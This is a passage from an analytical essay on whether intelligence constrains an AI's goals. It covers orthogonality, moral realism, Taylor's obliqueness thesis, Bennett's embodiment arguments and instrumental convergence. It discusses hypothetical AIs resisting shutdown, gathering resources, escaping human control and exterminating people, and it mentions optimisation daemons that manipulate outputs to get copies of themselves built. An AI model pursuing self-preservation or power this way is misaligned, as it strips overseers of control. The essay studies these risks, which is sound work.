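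He isn't troubled that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, because we can also imagine someone who denies evolution but reasons brilliantly about everything else. A few such people exist, yet we would expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. This is a fair point about what is likely, but it doesn't rule out the maximiser.

He also compares moral facts with mathematical ones. A machine that could take over the world would surely know calculus and that there are no married bachelors. Intelligent minds discover such facts even though nobody can see or touch them, and he suggests that they could discover moral facts too.

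A reader who also believes in moral facts gave a good answer in the online discussion. He argued that reasoning makes a mind's beliefs more coherent, but false moral beliefs don't seem to be incoherent. He pictured all possible beliefs as a spider's web with many clusters, each of them consistent, and nothing to mark the true one. A mind that started in the wrong part would grow more consistent without getting closer to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning can grasp new truths as well as make existing beliefs more coherent.

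Mathematical and moral facts also differ in how strongly a mind is pushed to correct its mistakes about them. A paperclip maximiser that gets its calculus wrong will build factories that fall down, but mistakes in ethics may not reduce the number of paperclips it makes, so it lacks the same pressure to correct them. Even if moral facts exist, a mind's values could therefore still depend on its technology, because the technology would determine where on the web it started.

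Bostrom replied to such arguments that an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. Bentham's Bulldog answers that developers train modern systems and use whatever comes out, rather than writing desires into them. If developers learned to write values in directly, he argues, they could write in good ones. He adds that an agent would overcome even a strong urge to make paperclips once it had felt pleasure, as people overcome some of the instincts that evolution gave them.

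Bentham's Bulldog is right about how developers make these systems, and this counts against the picture of a maximiser with its goal in a single line of code. But training can also give a system strong motives that nobody chose, and these are no easier to argue away than deliberate ones. Nobody designed smokers to crave nicotine, for example, and knowing the facts about smoking often doesn't stop the craving. Bentham's Bulldog expects a fully rational AI to be free of such weakness. But if "fully rational" includes acting on the best moral reasons, he has assumed what he needed to show.

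### Does knowledge improve people's goals?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips. He gives the example of people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy and literature and now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals, so he proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead of the orthogonality thesis.

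Aaronson's main reason is education, which has made people better at getting what they want, but which he thinks has done more than that: "it's also improved their goals". He credits it with widening people's sympathies and leading to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He says anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice cannot regard education as a means of moral improvement. Some readers objected that the thesis denies only a necessary link between intelligence and goals. That is true of Bostrom's version, but Aaronson had already granted that intelligence and good goals need not go together, and was arguing about whether they are likely to.

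The historical evidence is hard to interpret. Slavery ended and women gained rights in societies that were also getting richer and burning more coal and oil, and Morris explains much the same changes by the way people got their energy. Even if education was responsible, the people it changed were all human, and someone who learns what happened on slave ships may turn against slavery because she already hates to see people suffer. A mind that started without sympathy could learn the same facts and remain unmoved.

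Aaronson also calls the Second World War "a gargantuan, civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". He says the more moral side won, partly because its morality attracted the smarter people. But many of the scientists he names were Jewish and had good reason to avoid Nazi Germany, whatever their moral insight. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union. At most, the example shows that decency can help a country attract talent, not that intelligence makes people decent.

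Many people share Aaronson's expectation. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, British participants read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, whose low intelligence suddenly rose to a superhuman level. The instructions defined intelligence solely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. Participants still expected the change to make Tom or OmegaAI more concerned to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The effect was about twice as large for OmegaAI as for Tom (1.07 standard deviations against 0.56).

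This helps to explain why people find it natural to infer morality from intelligence, but it does not support the inference. People's expectations of an imaginary machine are evidence about human psychology, and Myers and Everett say that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. They accept that more capable AI systems tend to match human moral intuitions better, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training.

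### Gewirth's proof

The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in 1978 for something much stronger than a tendency. He thought that any agent who denies the rights of other agents contradicts itself. The mathematical linguist András Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, applied the argument to AI. In his outline, which leaves out several steps, the agent reasons roughly like this:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
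2. That purpose is good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I could not act for any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. Other agents have the same right to theirs.
7. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

The argument assumes very little about what the agent wants. In its first step, "good" means only that the agent values its purpose, so a paperclip maximiser could agree that its purpose is good. If the proof works, the maximiser would have to respect people's freedom and well-being, though it need not share any of their other values. Kornai wants the conclusion to bind machines in the same way that geometry prevents even the cleverest machine from squaring the circle with ruler and compass.

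Kornai called for a version of Gewirth's argument that a computer could check. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller produced one in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019). According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), the software exposed some minor flaws in the argument and helped to repair them. This is impressive, given that the critic Nielsen had been sure that the argument "just has to be wrong" somewhere. But a proof checker establishes only that a conclusion follows from certain premises and definitions, which an agent may not have to accept.

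The step from needing freedom to having a right to it is doubtful. A paperclip maximiser needs electricity and will guard its supply, but it need not think that someone who pulls the plug has wronged it. It can regard that person as an obstacle, like a storm that brings down the power lines. If it never claims a right for itself, consistency does not require it to grant one to anyone else.

Kornai sees further difficulties even if the proof is flawless. A machine might not recognise humans as agents, or it might refuse to be rational. People who believe that goldfish have a three-second memory may likewise treat them as automata. The philosopher Robert Nozick remarked that a person who doesn't mind being called irrational can go on believing what he did before, and Kornai notes that people live with contradictions all the time. He hopes for a further theorem showing that any system of reasoning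 that lacks Gewirth's conclusion is weaker than one that has it. Machines that respected the principle would then have an advantage over those that did not, and could restrain them.

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, suggest that an artificial mind might prove that it should respect people while its other drives carried on regardless, much as nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath because a more primitive part of the brain takes over. They propose joining a theorem prover to components that learn, and testing different ways of dividing control between them in an environment where the system can only prove theorems. The plan is sensible, but if a mind obeys a moral proof only when its builders have put the prover in charge, then whether it acts morally depends on its architecture, and intelligence alone is not enough.

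### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon attack the argument that a superintelligence could wipe us out, without arguing that it would be good. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

If intelligence is just skill at reaching a given goal, it can be combined with any goal. But a chess program is highly skilled in this sense and still harmless, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and recognise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, and they think general intelligence includes this ability. A mind that can widen the frame that far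 should also be able to ask whether winning matters.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who fear such a system assume it could think of winning by bribing its opponent or killing everyone, but not that it could think keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

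One possible reason for drawing the line there is that bribery would help the program win and scruples would not. Müller and Cannon's examples fit this explanation. They describe a general who gives up a battle to win the war and an adult who lets a child win at chess. The general still wants to win the war, and the adult presumably already cared about the child. In each case the wider view serves an aim the person had all along. A program that gave up its only final goal would need some other standard by which to judge that goal.

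Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from coming to believe it. A superintelligence could consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be less likely than we are to believe it. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping promises is no better than breaking them when the number of wins is the same, and a superintelligence would see that. If "better" means something else, such as "in keeping with the Ten Commandments", the program could agree that killing everyone would be worse and still not care.

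That reply works only if no objective sense of "better" would move the program once the program understood it. Häggström doubts that any would, but admits that he has not ruled it out. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not discover a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that such a switch would show that its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. He later conceded that his answer was a little circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed goal of that kind, which is false if the Tall Order is right.

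So the dilemma shows that a dangerous superintelligence could probably question its goal, but not that it would have a reason to give the goal up.

### From knowing to caring

Dung says a superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and always give the right answer about what it ought to do, without wanting to do it. Internalists seem to rule this out, because they hold that someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Many of them hold only a weaker version, which applies only to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung grants them the strong version and argues that it still doesn't help them.

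He asks us to consider an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and feels no pull to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such people can exist but deny that the professor is making real moral judgments when she says "ought", perhaps because she means only what other people call "ought". They would have to say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips. Denying that the machine had really judged killing to be wrong would not make it any less dangerous.

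A moral realist could answer that such a machine does not truly know the moral facts, and so is less intelligent than we supposed. But refusing to call the machine intelligent would not make it any less capable, as with Yudkowsky's builders of Dyson spheres. The realist needs to show that a mind without real moral judgment would also be worse at something other than moral judgment.

The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together with sensitivity to other features of the world, so that a mind could not easily lose one without damage to the other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung replies that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a finished paperclip maximiser to argue itself out of its goal, but it is less effective against Railton, whose suggestion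 is about how minds learn. If learning to understand people usually brought some concern for them, most minds that learned this way might care about people, even if there were no moral facts.

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered four challenges to the usual account of AI goals, including moral realism and the messiness of human motives. He judged the criticisms "far from conclusive", but thought they were good reason to treat predictions based on that account as tentative.

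A mind that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might still be bad for us. Häggström repeats Bostrom's suggestion that pleasure may be the only thing that matters morally. If so, a superintelligence would have strong reason to convert all the matter it could, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this consequence and says that if killing us is objectively good, it ought to happen. Moral convergence would make a mind's values independent of its technology, but those values might still differ from ours.

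### What would count as evidence

If minds with very different origins came to agree about morality, that would support the argument, provided that nothing else explained the agreement. Agreement among present language models is weak evidence, because they learn from much the same human writing. A better test would use systems built by separate teams, with different architectures and rewards and no exposure to human moral ideas. If several of them concluded that pain matters whoever feels it, and the more capable systems agreed more often, their technology could hardly explain this, since it would differ from one system to the next.

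Moral agreement among intelligent systems would be stronger evidence of moral truth on some questions than on others. Systems that deal with each other repeatedly may learn to keep promises because it benefits them, so agreement about promises would show very little. Agreement that it is wrong to hurt a creature that can never retaliate or return a favour would be stronger evidence.

They would also have to act on their conclusions. For example, a system rewarded only for making paperclips might discover that one of its machines is hurting animals and shut the machine down, even though this means making fewer paperclips and nobody has ever rewarded it for mercy. That would be evidence that knowing about harm can lead to caring about it. If the system described the animals' pain accurately but left the machine running, that would support Dung's view, especially if more capable systems did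 the same.

Such an experiment would be hard to interpret. A system that had never encountered human moral ideas might have no word for "wrong", so researchers would have to decide which of its outputs counted as moral claims. If they looked only at its behaviour, they could not distinguish a mind that knew the moral truth but did not care about it from one that had never found it.

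## The view that goals are bound up with how a mind is built

It is hard to tell from any agent's behaviour what it knows and what it cares about. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks that most minds have no sharp line between the two. Her obliqueness thesis is that much of what steers a mind tends to change as it becomes more intelligent, but that minds do not all end up in the same place. In the usual picture, beliefs and goals are separate parts of a mind. As the mind gets smarter, its beliefs grow more accurate and so come to resemble those of other smart minds, while its goals stay the same.

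So Taylor rejects both the convergence thesis and strong orthogonality, the claim that a goal makes an intelligent agent harder to create only to the extent that the goal is hard to pursue. She does not discuss technology as such, but if minds' goals change as they learn, and change in different directions for different minds, a mind's architecture could help determine how its goals change. Her arguments are informal, as she says, and some are much better than others.

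### Minds that cannot do the sums

In the theory of rational choice, an ideal agent assigns a probability to every way the world might be and a utility to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. It revises the probabilities as evidence comes in and takes the action with the highest average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it had such a utility function.

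No real agent can do the sums. A world with only 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Agents therefore take shortcuts, which often leave their preferences inconsistent. Suppose an agent with a cherry prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. A trader can offer it a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny, then the original cherry for the apple and a penny. The agent accepts each time and ends up with the same cherry and three fewer pennies.

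A more intelligent agent would notice that its preferences were inconsistent and change them. Taylor concludes that intelligence and values are correlated, because intelligent agents tend to have more consistent preferences than unintelligent ones. This contradicts strong orthogonality. She thinks it also casts doubt on the weaker thesis that any goal is possible at any level of intelligence, since an agent that kept badly inconsistent preferences could not be very intelligent.

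But consistency limits the form of an agent's preferences much more than their content. An agent that always prefers more paperclips to fewer is consistent, and the fruit trader could not exploit it. Bostrom allows that some agents are too simple to hold a complicated goal. With little change to his thesis, he could also allow that some goals are too inconsistent for a clever agent to hold.

The argument matters more for an agent that is still becoming consistent. The fruit lover can escape the trader by reversing any one of its three preferences, and each choice gives it a different favourite fruit. Consistency does not determine which preference it reverses. It might reverse the one it learned last or the one it happened to check first, depending on its architecture. Two agents could therefore start with the same inconsistent preferences and end up with different goals because they resolved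 the inconsistency differently.

### Same choices, different values

Taylor next argues that we can often describe the same agent as having different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose a farmer called Ada thinks that a wet summer and a dry one are equally likely. Planting rice would be worth 10 to her in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one. Planting wheat would be worth 4 either way. Rice is worth 5 on average and wheat 4, so she plants rice.

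Her neighbour Carl thinks a wet summer is twice as likely as a dry one, but he cares half as much about whatever happens in a wet summer. For him, rice is worth 5 in a wet summer and 0 in a dry one, and wheat is worth 2 and 4. The averages are 3.33 for rice and 2.67 for wheat, so he plants rice too. Both of his averages are two-thirds of Ada's, and the same would be true of any other crop, so they will always make the same choice.

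This works for any number of possible worlds. We can multiply the probability of each world w by any positive number m(w), rescale the results to add up to one, and divide every utility in that world by m(w). The two changes cancel when we multiply probability by utility, so the agent's choices stay the same.

Taylor argues that few people would expect an agent's beliefs to vary independently of its intelligence, so if we can redescribe part of its values as beliefs, we should not expect its values to vary independently either. She considers this weaker than her argument about inconsistent preferences, and there are two reasons to agree.

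The example requires utility to depend on the world as well as on the outcome. The wheat harvest is the same in both summers, but Carl values it at 2 in a wet summer and 4 in a dry one. That makes sense if he wants grain for some further purpose, since it may be worth less when everyone has plenty, but it makes less sense if grain is a final goal. If an agent simply wants paperclips, and a paperclip is worth the same to it in every world, we can discover its probabilities by letting it choose the world in which it would win a box of paperclips.

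The other reason is that evidence affects Ada and Carl in the same way. Suppose they both hear a forecast that is three times as likely before a dry summer as before a wet one. The table shows the results, with the wet-summer figure first in each pair.

| | Probabilities | Value of rice | Value of wheat | Average for rice | Average for wheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada before the forecast | 1/2, 1/2 | 10, 0 | 4, 4 | 5 | 4 |
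| Carl before the forecast | 2/3, 1/3 | 5, 0 | 2, 4 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| Ada after the forecast | 1/4, 3/4 | 10, 0 | 4, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Carl after the forecast | 2/5, 3/5 | 5, 0 | 2, 4 | 2 | 3.2 |

Both switch to wheat, though neither their values nor their starting probabilities have changed. A defender of orthogonality could say that an agent's starting probabilities and utilities together make up the part of it that intelligence does not change, even if there is more than one way to divide that part into beliefs and values. Taylor anticipates this reply, and doubts that realistic minds contain a part that reflection does not change.

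Her doubt is more convincing for some kinds of machinery than for others. She compares apparent values in the brain to what a system learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how well each available action will turn out. An estimate of 0.8 for pressing a lever might reflect an 80% chance of a drink worth 1 or a 40% chance of a drink worth 2, and the system need not represent the chance and the worth separately. Beliefs and values are then mixed in the machinery itself, not just hard for an observer to tell apart. But an engineer could still train the same network with a reward for avoiding drinks, so the mixing does not by itself limit which goals the system could have.

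### Values that change with thought

Taylor's preferred model of a limited reasoner is logical induction, an algorithm that researchers at her former institute designed to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which programs bet on statements and a theorem prover settles the bets as it finds proofs. More programs join over time, and the market price of a statement serves as its probability. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but its probabilities become more consistent the longer it runs.

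Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, so the theorem prover never settles bets on them. Their probabilities can end up almost anywhere, depending on how the market began. This counts against convergence, because two such systems could reason for ever and still disagree. But the probabilities still change as each system reasons, because the market keeps adjusting them to fit its other results. Taylor suggests that a designer could add symbols for utility to such a system. Its judgments about value would then change as it reasoned, without having to match those of other systems.

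This shows that someone could design a mind whose values change with thought, but not that every intelligent mind must be like that. A designer could instead define utility as the number of paperclips and use logical induction only to estimate how many paperclips each action would produce.

Taylor thinks that simple divisions of this kind tend to fail when the system has enough computing power. A system that searches through huge numbers of programs for good predictors may find one that is itself a planner with its own aims. In a logical inductor, for example, one of the betting programs might manipulate the probabilities to get somebody to build a copy of it in the real world. Researchers call such programs optimisation daemons. If they are hard to avoid, Armstrong's plan to connect an oracle to an AI with any chosen goal is harder than it looks, because the oracle might already contain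 a program with its own goal.

Most of these failures come from thought experiments about idealised systems with vast resources. They give designers good reason to doubt that a system will pursue the goal they wrote down. They are evidence against the claim that every goal is equally easy to install, but they do not rule out a design that keeps its predictions separate from its goal.

### When the goal refers to things that do not exist

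A paperclip counter must also be able to recognise a paperclip. Taylor points out that the most natural way to specify a utility function is to start with an ontology, a list of the things that exist, and then assign utilities to arrangements of them. More intelligent agents tend to discover that their lists were wrong.

Suppose an agent wants two bells on opposite sides of the galaxy to ring at the same moment. In Newton's physics, all observers would agree on whether they did, but in Einstein's, two observers moving at different speeds can disagree by thousands of years and both be right. An agent that learns this must decide whose measurements count, because its original goal doesn't specify. It might use its own clock or the average motion of the stars, and each choice gives it a different goal.

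Many discoveries don't cause this problem. People who wanted gold could go on wanting it after chemists learned that its atoms have 79 protons. Taylor would consider this the ideal case, in which the new description agrees with the old one and adds detail. She compares the harder cases to discovering that a house has more rooms than you thought and that they connect in different ways. You can still match your old floor plan to the new one, but only by distorting it. She thinks major advances in physics have been more like this.

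If there are several ways to distort the plan, a mind's architecture may determine which one the mind uses. Taylor concludes that intelligence affects values by changing the ontology they depend on, and that strong orthogonality is therefore false. She suggests that humans face the same problem. Evolution gave us desires for things like food and social acceptance long before anyone knew modern physics, and some people who learn physics begin to suspect that free will and morality are unreal.

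Taylor also suggests that paperclips matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence and would be an unnatural category for much smarter ones. This is less convincing, because a superintelligence that wanted to predict what happens in offices would still need the concept of a paperclip, even if it could also describe one in terms of quantum fields.

A better reason to expect trouble is that a maximiser would search for whatever took the fewest resources to make and still counted as a paperclip. It would have to decide whether a bent wire a thousandth of a millimetre long was a paperclip, and whether a paperclip had to be able to hold paper. Office workers can ignore these questions, but the answers could determine whether the maximiser filled the universe with usable paperclips or with microscopic bits of wire. Two maximisers that agreed about every paperclip on Earth could therefore aim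 for very different futures.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, thinks there might be a general method for carrying goals from any ontology to any other. He regards Taylor's failure to find a satisfactory one as very weak evidence that none exists. Taylor replies that an agent could try to measure how much each translation distorts its old goal and choose the smallest distortion, but she thinks the choice of measure would be more a matter of preference than of rationality. If she is right, two equally intelligent minds could learn the same physics and revise the same goal differently. Their architecture would matter less if a general method exists and intelligent minds tend to find it.

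Taylor adds that reflection can change people's values even without a new physical theory. Someone might think that she would cease to exist if other atoms of the same kind replaced those in her body, then change her mind once she realises that the new atoms would not differ in any relevant way. Taylor says that people who think more about such puzzles are more likely to accept certain counterintuitive answers. That may be partly because of the kind of people who choose to spend years on them, and because they read each other's work. Still, it seems plausible that people sometimes stop caring about a distinction when they notice that it is arbitrary.

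### Goals that come cheap

Taylor's most direct argument from architecture to goals concerns the amount of code that a mind needs. She interprets strong orthogonality as implying roughly this:

code for the agent ≈ code for its intelligence + code for its goal + a constant

This would be false if the goal could share code with the intelligence. Suppose a complete definition of a human smile takes 5,000 bits. A mind that predicts people's behaviour may already have a smile detector, so the goal of making people smile might need only 50 extra bits to refer to that detector. A mind that has learned only about metal would need all 5,000. Taylor's own example is a mind that understands the world by comparing it to abstract algebraic structures. It would need few extra bits to represent goals about such structures, though a human would find those goals bizarre.

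Goals that take fewer extra bits to specify could also be more likely. If each extra bit in a design's description halves its probability, as in AIXI's weighting of possible worlds, a design that is 30 bits shorter is about a billion times more likely. Nobody chooses minds in quite this way, and it is unclear how closely real training methods follow such a rule. But evolution and machine training both work by modifying what is already there, so both might plausibly favour goals that reuse existing parts.

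The effect may be weaker in more intelligent minds. A superintelligence would already have concepts for smiles, paperclips, malaria and almost everything else people's goals have involved. With a list of a million concepts, it could specify any one of them in about 20 bits. Its architecture might then make little difference to which goal took the fewest bits to specify. But if a mind acquires its goals early and protects them as it grows, the concepts it had when it was simple could influence its goals for as long as it exists.

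### How much of orthogonality survives?

Defenders of the weak thesis have replied that they already accept most of the premises of arguments like Taylor's. One commenter pointed out that researchers who believe in orthogonality have long discussed changes of ontology and the difficulty of specifying human values, and asked what any of this had to do with whether an intelligent agent *could* have a given goal. This is a good defence because, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* observes, the usual arguments for orthogonality concern only what is possible. A mind can be a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser even if it revises its definition of a paperclip or was a thousand times harder to build than another mind.

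Taylor is mainly interested in forecasting, so she pays more attention to the strong thesis. She agrees that many possible minds have values unlike ours. A commenter who shares her view complained that when someone predicts that an AI would adopt complex and interesting goals, others respond with "but orthogonality thesis!", as though the possibility of a paperclip maximiser refuted the prediction.

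She has more trouble saying how strongly intelligence and values are related. Her rough guess is that the two are about three degrees apart, so almost perfectly aligned, but she admits it is unclear what question this answers. A critic replied that a theory of obliqueness is meaningless if it cannot specify the angles. He thought people working on AI alignment should treat beliefs and values as independent, much as someone calculating the path of a shell ignores the curvature of space. That approximation is sensible if the connection is weak, but we don't know how large the error is for minds, as we do for shells.

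Dai's main reply is that Taylor's thesis changes less in practice than she thinks. If mature superintelligences can end up with different values, and we could recognise only some of those values as ours, it matters as much as ever which superintelligence people build. He adds that Yudkowsky anticipated similar complications in his proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Taylor answers that this assumes human values easily survive the necessary changes of ontology. She thinks we have less influence than Dai supposes, because any values we passed on would be translations that differed from the originals.

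Dai and Taylor agree, though, that an advanced mind could have unwelcome goals. Obliqueness does not imply that such a mind will be good, and Taylor rejects the philosopher Nick Land's stronger view that values converge as intelligence grows. Her thesis allows minds to differ permanently because they began with different architectures, and this part of it supports a role for technology in shaping values.

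### From hardware to ability

Taylor's arguments are mostly about how a mind represents what it knows and wants. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (2025), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett extends the case to hardware. He argues that intelligence depends on embodiment and that embodiment favours some goals over others, so intelligence and goals are not independent. In the first version of his abstract he directed this against the "strong" orthogonality thesis, but he later dropped the word "strong".

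Bennett's *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024) explains the first step with three functions, where f₁ is a piece of software, f₂ is the hardware that interprets it, and f₃ is the surroundings in which it succeeds or fails. The software's success depends on the whole combination f₃(f₂(f₁)), so we cannot judge it from f₁ alone. For example, a program might send the signal "1" whenever a robot reaches a staircase. The robot looks careful if its motors treat 1 as "stop", but falls down the stairs if they treat it as "go". Bennett calls the idea of a mind made purely of software "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind controlled the body through a gland in the brain.

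His main example is AIXI, an ideal agent that gives more weight to possible worlds that shorter programs can produce. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI's definition includes a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written in its language.

The choice of machine makes little difference to pure prediction, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long the prediction continues. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee holds once the agent has to act.

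Their proof starts with any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "always do nothing". They then describe a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives it no further reward once it disobeys. They call this outcome hell. On a suitably contrived reference machine, the program for this world is so short that AIXI starts out almost certain that the world is real.

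Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and AIXI gives the hellish world a probability of 99%. Suppose also that it expects an average reward of 0.3 from obeying. Disobeying would earn nothing in the hellish world and an average of at most 1 in a normal one, so its expected average reward is at most 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys. As long as it does so, the two worlds produce the same observations, so it never gets any evidence against the hellish one. It would disobey only if the average reward it expected from obeying fell to about 0.01 or less.

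With a badly chosen reference machine, AIXI could guess the next binary digit correctly only a third of the time, although tossing a coin would make it right half the time. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its weighted average reward across all computable worlds, where the weights also depend on a reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of machine for AIXI can bring its score on this measure arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, some choice of machine for the test would give an agent that does nothing a nearly perfect score.

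Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They also describe making the agent explore more as a partial remedy. An agent that sometimes broke the rule to see what happened could find out that it was not in hell. But it would also have to try things it expected to be extremely dangerous, and in some worlds they would be that dangerous.

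This strongly supports Bennett's claim that we cannot measure such an agent's ability independently of a reference machine, but it does not show that the agent's goal depends on the machine. Every version of AIXI in these proofs has the same goal, to maximise reward. The version that does nothing behaves much like an agent that values idleness for its own sake, and Taylor might say that the two descriptions are hard to separate. But this version would stop being idle if it no longer expected any reward from idleness, whereas an agent that valued idleness for its own sake would not.

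A reference machine is also more like a set of prior assumptions than a body or a chip, because it determines which worlds AIXI considers likely before it has observed anything. An ordinary computer can imitate a different computer exactly, if slowly, and a program run on the imitation would make the same choices. Bennett's robot does depend on its motors, because they affect what its signals do in the world. But changing only the chips that run a mind, while keeping its calculations and its connections to the world the same, would not change its prior assumptions or its goals.

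### From bodies to goals

Bennett therefore needs his second step, that a body favours some goals over others. He formalises this step in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*. He starts with a set of possible states of the world and treats each fact as the set of states in which it is true. A body, or any other system in which thinking happens, can register or bring about only a limited range of facts, which he calls its vocabulary. A task consists of some inputs in that vocabulary and the outputs that count as correct for them. Bennett says a body is "already goal directed in the sense that it constrains what might be described".

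A system's vocabulary can rule out most goals without determining which of the remaining goals it has. Suppose a thermostat can represent only "cold", "warm", "heater on" and "heater off". It cannot have a goal about paperclips, because it cannot represent them. But if exactly one heater setting is correct for each temperature, there are still four possible tasks. The thermostat could run the heater only when the room is cold, only when it is warm, all the time or never.

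Bennett's definitions leave this choice open. He says that calling some outputs correct and others incorrect is "arbitrary", and he assumes that all tasks in a given vocabulary are equally likely, because he does not want to build a preference for some goals into the environment. These assumptions are reasonable for a theory of learning, but they leave the theory unable to explain why a body would have one goal rather than another.

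He also argues that every body is optimal for some goal, just as every policy is optimal for some body. This may be true, but being well suited to a goal is different from having it. Someone with the ideal build for rowing may have no wish to row. For the argument to work, there must be a reason why minds would come to want what their bodies are good at.

In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Bennett avoids this gap by treating the purpose of a system as what it does. If that is what "goal" means, then changing a robot's motors can change its goal. But then a robot that keeps falling down the stairs while trying to reach the kitchen has the purpose of falling down the stairs. The orthogonality thesis is about what an agent is trying to achieve, so Bennett is partly addressing a different question. His complaint about the other side is fair, though, because Legg and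 Hutter's definition of intelligence assumes from the start that intelligence can be separated from goals.

A weaker version of his second step is more plausible. A learning robot with wheels will succeed more often at tasks that involve rolling than at those that involve climbing. If its training reinforces whatever succeeds, it may come to like rolling for its own sake. A robot with legs and the same training might come to like climbing. The body would then affect the final goal, but only because of how the training worked. If the trainers rewarded both robots only for reaching the top of a hill, both might just want to get there, and their bodies would affect only the route.

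A body's needs can also give a mind goals. A robot that runs on batteries has a reason to find a charger whatever else it wants, but charging is then only an instrumental goal. Animals want food even when they are not thinking about anything they need it for. This difference seems to come from natural selection, since animals that ate only when they saw a reason to would have left fewer descendants. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is full of values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Bennett's doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), likewise traces goal-directed behaviour to processes such as natural selection. A body's needs can become a mind's final goals if minds that lack those goals keep disappearing, but an artificial mind whose makers recharge it every night is not under that pressure.

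## The view that competition decides which goals survive

Some writers expect that advanced artificial minds will have to compete with one another for electricity, with nobody to recharge them, and think that this competition will determine what they want. Their argument builds on instrumental convergence, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis also accept.

### Different goals, same means

Bostrom observes that things such as survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had the idea first, called such tendencies "basic drives" and expected all advanced AI systems to have them unless something specifically counteracted them.

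Survival is the simplest case. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off first. It therefore has a reason to stay on, even if it places no value on its own existence. The strength of that reason depends on how much the robot is needed to get the coffee. If an identical robot were already on its way to the kitchen, the first would lose little by shutting down.

The case of resources is less obvious, because some goals seem to need very few. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them, but can't be quite certain that it has counted correctly. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance of a mistake, and that each further check would cut the remaining chance to a tenth. The first check lowers the chance of a mistake by 0.9 percentage points and the second by 0.09. The gains soon become tiny, but if the agent gives up nothing by checking,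 it will carry on, and it will keep gathering materials for better counting machines. An agent that cared only about its home planet could similarly use the rest of the galaxy for computers and defences.

Both cases depend on what an agent would have to give up. If rivals have already taken the nearby stars, the agent may have no reason to build spaceships. Bostrom says nobody fully understands how the presence of other powerful agents would change these calculations.

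### Would most agents choose power?

Survival and resources are both forms of power, meaning the ability to affect what happens. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines mathematically whether agents with unknown goals would tend to choose more power. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, in which each path ends in an outcome. In this model, an agent has more power when it can distribute probability over the outcomes in more ways. The agent maximises expected utility, but its utilities are drawn at random. Tarsney assumes only that the method of drawing them favours no outcome in advance, rules out no range of goals, and practically never produces an agent indifferent to everything.

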